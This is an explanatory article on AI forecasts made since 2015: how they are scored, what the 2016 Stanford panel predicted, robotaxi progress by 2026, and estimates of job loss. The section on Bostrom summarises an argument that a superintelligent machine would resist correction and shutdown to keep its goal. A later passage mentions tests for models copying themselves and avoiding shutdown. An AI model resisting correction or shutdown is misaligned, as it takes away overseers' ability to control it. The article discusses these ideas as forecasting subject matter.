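# Forecasts of AI's impact between 2015 and 2030: predictions of transformation and of catastrophe, and how they have fared

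## What an AI forecast claims and how it can be scored

Forecasts of AI's impact are predictions about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, how widely people will use it, and how that use will change society. Researchers, companies, economists, professional forecasters and campaigners have made many of them since 2015, often with 2030 as the target year. Some forecasters expect faster economic growth and scientific progress, others expect mass unemployment or even human extinction, and quite a few people take both outcomes seriously. By late 2026, some of these forecasts are old enough to check.

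Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to prove wrong. Much of this imprecision comes from the vocabulary.

### AGI, HLMI and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human authors directed and checked it. The review also reports that some people reserve the term for systems that set and pursue their own goals, and others for systems that can automate AI research. A related term, "transformative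 AI", covers AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 under one of these definitions can consistently expect it decades later under another.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that HLMI exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding jobs such as jury service that call for a human. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) uses the same core wording, so the surveys can be compared over time. "Every task" is a much higher bar than "most economically valuable work". Definitions of HLMI also vary. Sarma and colleagues note that another survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, used the term for machines that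 can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues also asked when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in Rose Hadshar's account of a 2022 forecasting tournament, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This gives a judge few criteria for deciding whether a forecast came true. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, wrote a stricter definition for a later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It counts extinction, and also a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million,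 for at least a million years. These thresholds are exact, but nobody could observe the full million years needed to confirm such a collapse. The definition also excludes a future in which billions of people live comfortably under AI systems that they can't overrule, which many people who worry about existential risk would want to include.

### Capability, deployment and impact

Even when its terms are defined, a forecast may concern any of three stages, which Sarma and colleagues distinguish in their work for RAND. A capability exists once any system has it, probably first inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people build that capability into widely used products and workflows. Impact, which they call societal transformation, begins when AI measurably changes productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

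In an invented example, a forecaster writes in 2021 that AI will replace her country's court translators by the end of 2026. In 2025 a system outscores certified translators in a blind test on legal documents, so she is right about capability with a year to spare. Her forecast is harder to score on deployment, because by 2026 four courts in ten run their papers through the system, but the law still requires a certified translator to sign every page. She is wrong about impact, since the number of court translators falls only from 5,000 in 2021 to 4,900 in 2026, partly because cheap drafts lead courts to translate papers they used to leave untranslated. Her admirers and critics can therefore both cite accurate facts, such as the blind test result and the employment figures, to support opposite verdicts on her forecast.

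Forecasters who seem to disagree are often predicting different things. AI researchers tend to forecast capability and economists tend to forecast impact, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. Forecasters also disagree about how long impact will lag behind capability. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after it first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and very capable systems might help with their own deployment. Those who expect slow change reply that sign-ups are a poor measure of how deeply an economy has absorbed a technology. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that AI will take as long as electricity did.

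### Dates, medians, probabilities and conditions

The simplest forecast is a single date, such as "AGI in 2029". It includes no measure of uncertainty, so a reader can't tell whether the forecaster would be very surprised by 2033 or consider it only a little late.

A median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, is more informative. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. Together, these figures describe a very wide spread, with half of the probability after 2047. Readers may miss this and take 2047 as the predicted arrival date if it is quoted alone. If HLMI did not appear by the end of 2027, that would hardly count against such a forecast.

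"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group of people. If five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 40%, their median is 1%, while their mean is just over 10%. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which one they are looking at.

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. Hadshar reports that after the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) about human extinction. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.225%. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070 was 1%. Quoting the 1% as their overall estimate would overstate their concern more than fourfold. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2070, the 1% forecast can't be scored. Some conditions are easy to miss. Respondents to the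 HLMI question, for instance, had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so their answers couldn't be scored if a war halted research.

### Resolution, the Brier score and calibration

Resolving a forecast means judging it right or wrong by a rule fixed in advance. The rule needs a deadline, a threshold, a source for the measurement and somebody to decide doubtful cases. "AI will replace court translators" has none of these. "The national statistics office will report fewer than 2,500 court translators for December 2026" has the first three but doesn't name anyone to decide doubtful cases.

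Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting platforms have to pick concrete criteria for AGI, that these are narrower than what most people mean by the term, and that they probably make the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys. A platform's question may therefore resolve while the broader one that people cared about stays open. Survey definitions are hard to score for a different reason. Respondents had to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and an individual task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. If no laboratory tries, a judge has to guess whether one could have succeeded.

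For forecasts that do resolve, a common measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident miss scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Here are two invented forecasters on the court translators:

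| Event by the end of 2026 | Outcome | Asha's probability | Asha's score | Ben's probability | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system beats certified translators in a blind test | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
| More than half of courts use it | 0 | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Employment of court translators halves | 0 | 10% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average | | | 0.07 | | 0.43 |

Ben did better on capability but worse overall, and even worse than someone who said 50% each time. Because the formula squares the error, a miss by 90 percentage points is penalised 81 times as heavily as a miss by 10. Forecasters also get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she states 70%, and a worse 0.30 if she rounds up to 100% for effect.

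Three questions are far too few to rank forecasters. Assessing calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, takes many more. If Asha is well calibrated, about four in five of the events to which she gives 80% should occur. Good calibration isn't enough, because someone who gives the long-run average for every question can be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new.

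Calibration is hard to judge for AGI forecasts because AGI's arrival is a one-time event, and Sarma and colleagues stress that no such forecasts have resolved. Forecasters who succeed on near-term, well-specified questions may not succeed on distant, vague ones. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 older predictions about AI's arrival and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

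### Why surviving to 2030 settles so little

Scoring hardly works for forecasts of human extinction from AI. Nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened, and if it doesn't happen by the forecast date, everyone who gave it a small chance gets a score close to perfect. People can observe only survival, and a few years of it are weak evidence about the risk.

Suppose that two forecasters consider the 77 years from the start of 2023 to the start of 2100. One puts the chance of extinction through AI at 5%, the other at 50%. Suppose also that each of them thinks the risk is the same every year. If R is the risk over the whole period, the risk over the first seven years is

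1 − (1 − R)^(7/77)

The 5% forecaster's yearly risk is roughly 0.07%, which adds up to about 0.5% by 2030. The 50% forecaster's is roughly 0.9%, which adds up to about 6%. So the more pessimistic forecaster still gave humanity about a 94% chance of reaching 2030, and the other gave it about 99.5%.

Survival should multiply an onlooker's odds on the 50% view, relative to the other, by the ratio of those two numbers, 0.94 to 1, which lowers them by about 6%. An onlooker who first found the two views equally credible would now give the pessimist's view a 48.5% chance of being right instead of 50%. The forecasters' Brier scores for 2030 would be about 0.00002 and 0.004. Both are very good by ordinary standards, even though one forecaster gave humanity only a 50% chance of surviving.

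The constant rate is a simplification, because the danger from AI presumably depends on how capable the systems are and how much control people give them, and both change. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament put most of their risk late. Hadshar gives the AI experts' median forecasts for extinction, which the tournament counted as a population below 5,000, as 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. A constant rate that reached 3% by 2100 would imply nearly 0.3% by 2030, more than ten times their figure. If risk rises as they forecast, survival to 2030 is almost no evidence. Survival can seriously weaken only forecasts of near-term extinction. If a forecaster put 40% on extinction before 2030, for example, survival would lower the odds on that view by about 40%.

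The calculation also ignores evidence that emerges before any catastrophe, such as accidents, near misses and tests of what the systems can do. That evidence may not change opinions much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people, half of them sceptical and half concerned about AI risk, to look for questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that models had dangerous capabilities such as copying themselves autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the two sides. That figure is an average over possible answers, and an alarming result could move the sceptics further. A gradual loss of human control is even harder to score, since it might not happen on any identifiable date.

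### Frames and question wording

A forecast is usually presented to the public in a frame that emphasises its benefit or danger, a cause, a remedy, or who ought to act. Suppose a forecast gives a 60% chance that AI will draft most court translations by 2028. A software company could present this as justice for people who speak minority languages, while a translators' union could present it as a threat to accuracy that parliament should stop. Both versions give the same probability and would resolve in the same way, so they would receive the same Brier score, however much the framing affects what people do next.

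Survey researchers use "framing" to mean the effect of a question's wording on the answer, rather than the effect of presentation on how an audience takes an existing forecast. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents in which year high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it was by a given year. People who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but put the same chance of full automation of labour at 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why, though the questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and respondents reached the question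 on full automation after thinking about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts about AI can affect its development, because investors, engineers and governments read them. Sarma and colleagues compare them to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that didn't keep pace with it expected to fall behind. An optimistic forecast for AGI can likewise attract money and talent, and so make AGI arrive sooner.

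If a warning leads to precautions that prevent a disaster, the forecaster who gave the disaster a high probability gets a bad Brier score even though the warning was useful. People whose warnings were mistaken can also claim that precautions prevented the disaster, and the Brier score is the same in both cases. A forecast conditional on governments passing no new rules helps a little, but if they do pass rules, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Some forecasters already allow for how people respond to warnings. Six of the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study lowered their estimates of AI risk during the study, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

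## The warnings of 2014 to 2016 and Stanford's forecast for life in 2030

In 2014 and early 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the technology entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates warned that very capable AI could become dangerous to humanity. In September 2016 a panel of experts convened by Stanford University found no sign of an imminent threat. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because most of the warnings had no date and the panel looked only as far as 2030.

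### What the warnings claimed

Bostrom made the most detailed case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that once machines become good enough at designing AI, they could quickly improve their successors until machines were far more capable than any human. High intelligence wouldn't guarantee humane goals, because a machine could pursue almost any goal intelligently. Whatever its goal, a machine would be more likely to achieve it by staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. A superintelligent machine with a carelessly specified goal would therefore have reasons to resist correction, and if it were far enough ahead of everyone else, nobody could stop it. Critics can reject this argument by doubting that improvement would be so fast, that one system would get so far ahead, or that engineers would ever build a machine with such an open-ended goal.

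Bostrom thought superintelligence somewhat likely this century, but he said his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being near. In the book's survey of experts, the median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. Bostrom thought the experts put too little probability on later dates.

Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He gave no date then, but in May 2015 he told a London conference that computers would overtake humans within 100 years. Gates wrote on Reddit in January 2015 that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and that their intelligence would become a concern a few decades later. None of these statements included a probability of disaster.

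Musk came closest to making a forecast that can now be checked. In October 2014 he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". A month later a comment under his name briefly appeared on the website Edge.org. It put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. The longer deadline passed in November 2024 without an AI catastrophe. But the comment didn't define "seriously dangerous", and it described a risk rather than predicting that the event would happen.

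### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI in January 2015. The signatories wrote that AI's potential benefits were huge and called for research on making AI systems do what people want. An attached list of research topics ran from unemployment and legal liability to keeping control of very capable machines. (A separate letter that July opposed autonomous weapons.)

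The January letter contained no date or probability, which helps explain why people with different views of the risk signed it. The signatories included Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, but also Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher on the committee that oversaw the Stanford study, who told the BBC the same month that he didn't think people would lose control of AI. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.1% can both want more safety research, so the long list of names shows little about how worried the signatories were.

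### How the Stanford panel worked

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) was the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which commissions a new panel every five years. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the 17-member panel. Most members were AI researchers from universities and companies, and a few worked on law, policy or economics.

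The committee overseeing the panel narrowed the task to a typical North American city in 2030, because cities and cultures vary so much around the world. This choice also excluded military uses. The panel picked eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. For each, it reviewed the previous fifteen years and projected the next fifteen.

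Looking back over an equal period made the panel more cautious in places. It noted, for example, that the first commercial robot vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2001 but that the many other home robots people expected had not followed. The members wrote as a group and used words such as "likely" and "soon" instead of probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the report or tell which members disagreed.

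Stone and colleagues found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. They also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. That claim has no deadline, and they didn't argue for it in any detail. They directed these remarks at films, novels and the popular press. They considered fear itself a hazard, since a suspicious society might slow AI down or drive it underground and so hinder work on safety. They took other dangers seriously, including biased data, intrusive surveillance and the concentration of AI's wealth in a small group.

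Researchers disagreed about whether "not imminent" was reassuring. Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and published the results that September in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. Of the 80 who answered, none expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it later and 25% said never. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had asked only about timing. A researcher can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still consider it extremely dangerous. They were right that the poll didn't support Etzioni's title. But timing does affect what to do about the danger, because safety work done decades early may not fit the machines people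 eventually build.

### Eight predictions from the domain chapters

Many of the panel's statements describe what AI "could" do if funders and regulators helped, which nobody can score. The chapter on low-resource communities consists almost entirely of such statements. The table below covers eight predictions specific enough to check.

The evidence on robots and flying vehicles comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who sat on the panel and has scored his own predictions every January since 2019. He reviewed both fields in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and again in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Brooks has decades of experience with robots, but he also runs a robot company, so he has a stake in his low opinion of other companies' machines.

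| Domain | The panel's prediction in 2016 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace" | Late. Driverless taxis serve 13 or 14 American cities but carry a tiny share of passengers |
| Transportation | Flying quadcopters won't be a common means of transport by 2030 | Holding. Brooks knows of no electric air taxi in commercial service |
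| Home robots | New research on robot arms becomes applicable in the home "perhaps around 2025" | Late. Brooks reports that makers of humanoid robots plan to have remote workers steer them in customers' homes |
| Healthcare | Devices help elderly people to cook and, if robot manipulation improves enough, to dress and use the toilet | The condition is unmet. Brooks has seen no solid demonstration of a robot giving such physical help |
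| Healthcare | No fully automated radiology by 2030, but AI helps to sort images and double-check them | Holding. Hospitals use such software, and radiologists still read scans |
| Education | AI tutors spread, but don't fully replace human teaching in schools | Holding. Many students use chatbots, and schools still rely on teachers |
| Public safety | By 2030 cities rely heavily on AI, including predictive policing | Open. Los Angeles police dropped a prediction program in 2020, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that year |
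| Entertainment | New tools make it easier to produce high-quality content, such as music | Came true. People can generate songs, pictures and video from a written request |

Some of the predictions that are holding were easy to make. Very few people in 2016 expected software to replace all schoolteachers by 2030, for example. The radiology prediction was harder because the panel predicted both a use for automation and a limit on it, and it has held up so far.

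The panel was too optimistic mainly about machines that have to move around among people. It warned that reliable hardware would be difficult and expensive and that robots would stay confined to narrow uses, but it also expected robots that could climb the stairs to a customer's front door. Brooks has seen no plausible demonstration of a robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house. He notes that today's food delivery robots involve at least three people per delivery: one loads the food, the customer takes it out, and a remote operator handles any problems.

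The report is inconsistent about flying vehicles. The overview lists them among the likely sights of 2030, but the transportation chapter predicts that drones will be widely available and flying passenger vehicles will remain rare. Whether the forecast looks right therefore depends on which passage a reader quotes.

### Why driverless cars looked close

The panel's confidence about cars came from rapid recent progress. In 2004 no team finished the driverless desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Eight years later Google's cars were driving themselves on public roads, and by 2016 they had covered more than 1.5 million miles. Tesla had added a form of self-driving to its customers' cars through a software update. Stone and colleagues expected sensing software to outperform people "in the near future" at the perception that driving requires, and planning to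 improve after that. They also cited a forecast that self-driving cars would be widely adopted by 2020.

They then forecast that, as a result, people would own fewer cars and live further from work, and that traffic jams and parking problems in cities would become obsolete. The members were more cautious in the detailed chapter, where they wrote that nobody knew how much better than people the cars would have to be before the public accepted them, and that empty cars driving to their next passenger might increase total traffic.

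Companies made much more precise promises at the time. Ford said in August 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service in 2021. Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. General Motors planned a large-scale robotaxi service for 2019, but all three companies missed these deadlines.

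These examples were typical. Brooks has kept a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of them has come true, even late. He chose the predictions himself and uses a strict definition of self-driving, so another judge might score them slightly higher, though probably still poorly.

Tesla kept missing its targets in 2025. According to Brooks, it started a robotaxi service in Austin with about 30 cars and a company employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October Musk promised 500 cars there by the end of the year, but by November he had cut this to about 60, double the existing fleet. He also wanted to open in six more cities by then, including Phoenix and Miami, but Tesla opened in none of them.

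### Brooks's slower predictions and how he scores them

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he wanted to counter exaggerated fears, such as that truck drivers would soon lose their jobs, and exaggerated hopes, such as that roads would soon be safe.

Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. For driverless taxis he set these limits:

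- a restricted service in one major American city, no earlier than 2021;
- a wider service in ten major cities, no earlier than 2025;
- a service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities, no earlier than 2028;
- a service in a major city that picks people up and drops them off anywhere they like, no earlier than 2032.

The prediction about ten cities did very well. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operated in five cities at the end of 2025 and reached ten in early 2026. Brooks had also specified that people would drive the same cars at other times, which hasn't happened. In mid-2026 he declared the prediction about 50 cities safe too, eighteen months early, because he thought Waymo could hardly grow from ten cities to 50 during 2027. Waymo passed ten before the end of 2026, so it needs to grow less than he assumed, but reaching 50 by the end of 2027 still looks very unlikely.

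Brooks has judged his prediction about a service that goes anywhere more generously. In his review of January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He didn't count it as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and because the cars won't stop in some places where human drivers would. For his prediction about 50 cities, though, he decided to accept services with remote helpers, which made that prediction easier to falsify, and it still seems safe. If he accepted remote helpers for the other prediction too, the limits on where the cars stop would be his only reason not to count an error of about eight years.

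A "no earlier than" prediction also can't fail if the technology never arrives, so it can show that a forecaster was too pessimistic but can hardly show that he was too optimistic. Brooks admits that he has sometimes been too optimistic. He predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Enthusiasts considered that gloomy, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

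His sceptical forecasts outside robotics have a weaker record. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his January warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner. None had come by late 2026, but he said only that there "may be" one, so the warning is as hard to score as Musk's.

### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities in total, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and notes that Waymo doesn't publish its exact fleet sizes.

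According to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, the company claimed 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, up from 50,000 in May 2024, with a fleet of about 3,000 cars. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports official California figures of 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day. The cars drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger. The Stanford panel's transportation chapter allowed for this extra traffic, which makes the overview's promise of an end to traffic jams look worse.

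Liberal.gr reports that Uber provides more than a million passenger trips an hour worldwide, so it carries Waymo's weekly total in less than half an hour. But Waymo's tenfold increase in 22 months is a doubling about every six and a half months. If Waymo could keep that up until the end of 2030, it would provide nearly 200 million rides a week, slightly more than Uber does now. Small services rarely keep growing that fast, and Hubbard describes Waymo's summer in California as sluggish. Still, four years is long enough that the panel's forecast for 2030 could look much better than it does today.

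The best-known safety figures come from Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of the company's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. That is strong evidence on injuries, although the company had an obvious interest in the result. The mileage is too small to show much about deaths. At the US rate of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to be involved in fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles.

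Average crash rates also don't capture failures that affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks infers that Waymo had too few people on duty. The company said it would change the software so the cars could proceed more decisively.

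Other problems have involved safety more directly. Liberal.gr reports that two federal agencies have investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and according to Brooks, the company pulled back from driving on freeways in May 2026 after several incidents. General Motors' Cruise, a former rival, suspended service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. General Motors shut it down in December 2024.

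How driverless these cars are depends on how often people intervene, which the companies don't publish. Brooks says people are believed to intervene every few miles. If he is right, robotaxis save less labour than they appear to, which affects the cost of expanding them. Within mapped areas and with some human help, the cars can now do what the panel expected. But they are still far from "commonplace", and the predicted new kind of city hasn't appeared.

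### Did each application need years of specialised work?

Many of the forecasts by Stone and colleagues rested on their view that AI systems were specialised for particular tasks, and that each application typically needed years of research and "careful, unique construction". On this view, a breakthrough in one domain does little for the others, progress is uneven and gradual, and society has time to adapt.

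This was a fair description of 2016, but it stopped being true of language within a few years. In June 2017, nine months after the report, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. In 2020 OpenAI showed that its model GPT-3, trained only to predict the next word of text, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Nobody had to build a separate system for each task. The panel also wrote that AI doesn't deliver life-changing products "as a bolt from the blue". The research behind ChatGPT was incremental, but the product must have felt fairly sudden to most of its users.

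Brooks did slightly better in 2018, when he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He admits he had no idea it would be language models. He also defends part of the older view, arguing that language models generate false information and so become useful only when engineers add mechanisms to limit their outputs and actions. Most applications still lack these, he says. His best example of success is coding assistants, which improved greatly in about a year of such work. That is much less time than the panel had in mind, though, and the engineers were adapting a general model that already existed.

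Driving fits the panel's description much better. Google began its driverless car project in 2009 but didn't offer the general public rides without a safety driver until 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. A driverless car needs expensive sensors and detailed testing in each new area. It also needs a very low rate of serious error, because a user can't discard its mistakes as she would a bad paragraph. The panel expected driverless cars too soon and general-purpose software too late. Both errors are understandable, because in 2016 cars were the most impressive demonstration of AI and chatbots were rather poor.

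### Long-term goals and the panel of 2021

The claim that nobody would soon build machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" is hard to judge, because the panel defined neither the goals nor "the near future". Since 2023 developers have built agents, language models that take many steps to finish a task, using tools such as a web browser. People assign these tasks, and an agent normally stops when it has finished, so most readers in 2016 would probably not have called its goals self-sustaining.

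The danger Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* comes from a machine that is too capable and too literal in pursuing a goal somebody gave it. The machine needn't form any intentions of its own, so the panel could be completely right about self-sustaining goals and still have dismissed a different worry from his.

The next Stanford panel, chaired by the computer scientist Michael Littman, published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The report called it urgent to think seriously about AI's downsides, a clear change of tone from 2016. It listed disinformation, discrimination, risks in medicine and too much faith in technical fixes as the most pressing dangers, but not machines that pursue dangerous goals. It discussed the progress GPT-3 represented, but judged that the field was still far from fully general AI.

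## Predictions of mass job loss

The Stanford panel of 2016 expected AI in the near term to replace mostly tasks rather than whole jobs. Other forecasters expected much heavier losses. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, classed 47% of American employment as at high risk of automation. That figure is not a forecast of unemployment, though many readers have taken it for one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 20% within five years.

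### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, asked which existing occupations computers could take over. They used O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. The 702 occupations they studied covered about 138 million jobs, or 97% of American employment in 2010.

Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, drawing on a workshop in Oxford and using their own judgment. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought the best computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

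To rate the other 632, they picked nine O*NET scores for things that machines did badly in 2013, such as working with the fingers, thinking up original ideas and persuading people. They then trained a classifier, a program that learned from the 70 labelled occupations which combinations of scores went with a 1. In essence, it gave every occupation a number f and converted that into a probability:

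P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives an automation probability of 0.5, and an f of 2 gives 0.88. Frey and Osborne counted every job in an occupation with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and these occupations employed 47% of workers. Another 19% worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% in occupations below 0.3.

They tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. It scored about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the labels fitted the nine scores well. But the test only compared the classifier with the researchers' own opinions, and if they had all overrated what machines could do in the same way, the classifier would have learned to do so too.

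Because of the cut-off, the 47% includes all the workers in an occupation at 0.71 and none of those in an occupation at 0.69. It therefore differs from the expected share of jobs that machines could do, which would weight each occupation's workers by the classifier's probability. Given the sizes of the three groups, that share could be anywhere from about 39% to 70%.

Frey and Osborne counted a job as high-risk if machines could potentially do it after some unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They said they weren't estimating how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs. A restaurant may keep its dishwasher because he costs less than a robot, but his job would still count towards the 47%. Two decades from 2013 is 2033, but no one will be able to tell from that year's unemployment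 rate whether the estimate was right.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to check. They expected machines to replace drivers, warehouse and factory workers and office clerks first, and they thought jobs requiring a lot of creativity would be safe for decades. They rated most jobs in management, science and computing as low risk. Language models have upset much of this order. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses an index of exposure to these models that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues built. Software developers and management consultants come near the top, and janitors and construction labourers near the bottom. The index doesn't cover robots, so it doesn't show that labourers are safe, but it does suggest that Frey and Osborne misjudged which abilities machines would take longest to acquire.

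### Why an OECD study found only 9%

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016) estimated that an average of 9% of jobs were automatable across 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The share ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

Most of the difference comes from how they treated people with the same job title. Frey and Osborne gave every worker in an occupation the same probability of automation, while Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks that individual workers do. For example, if an occupation-level study gives bookkeeping a probability of 0.8, all ten bookkeepers in a town count as high risk. But if seven of them spend much of the week calming clients and settling disputes, a study of individual tasks may count only the other three as high risk.

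Frey and Osborne could reply that they labelled an occupation automatable only if all its tasks were. The dispute is then partly about whether official job descriptions, which often leave things out, capture what people do at work.

The lower figure also depends on a cut-off. The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) summarises a later OECD study of 32 countries, which found that 14% of jobs had at least a 70% chance of automation and another 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%. A cut-off of 50% would give 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's 47%.

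Counting automatable tasks can also make jobs look safer than they are, because employers can rearrange work. If software does the accounts, one bookkeeper may be able to handle the clients that three used to serve. Two bookkeepers would then lose their jobs, even though the software couldn't do all of a bookkeeper's work.

### A world without work or a jobless future

Writers with very different politics cited the 47% estimate. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams used it in *Inventing the Future* (2015), which presents "a World Without Work" as a goal and argues that the left should demand full automation and free people from jobs they dislike. Martin Ford cited the same research in *Rise of the Robots* (2015), which he subtitled a warning about "the Threat of a Jobless Future".

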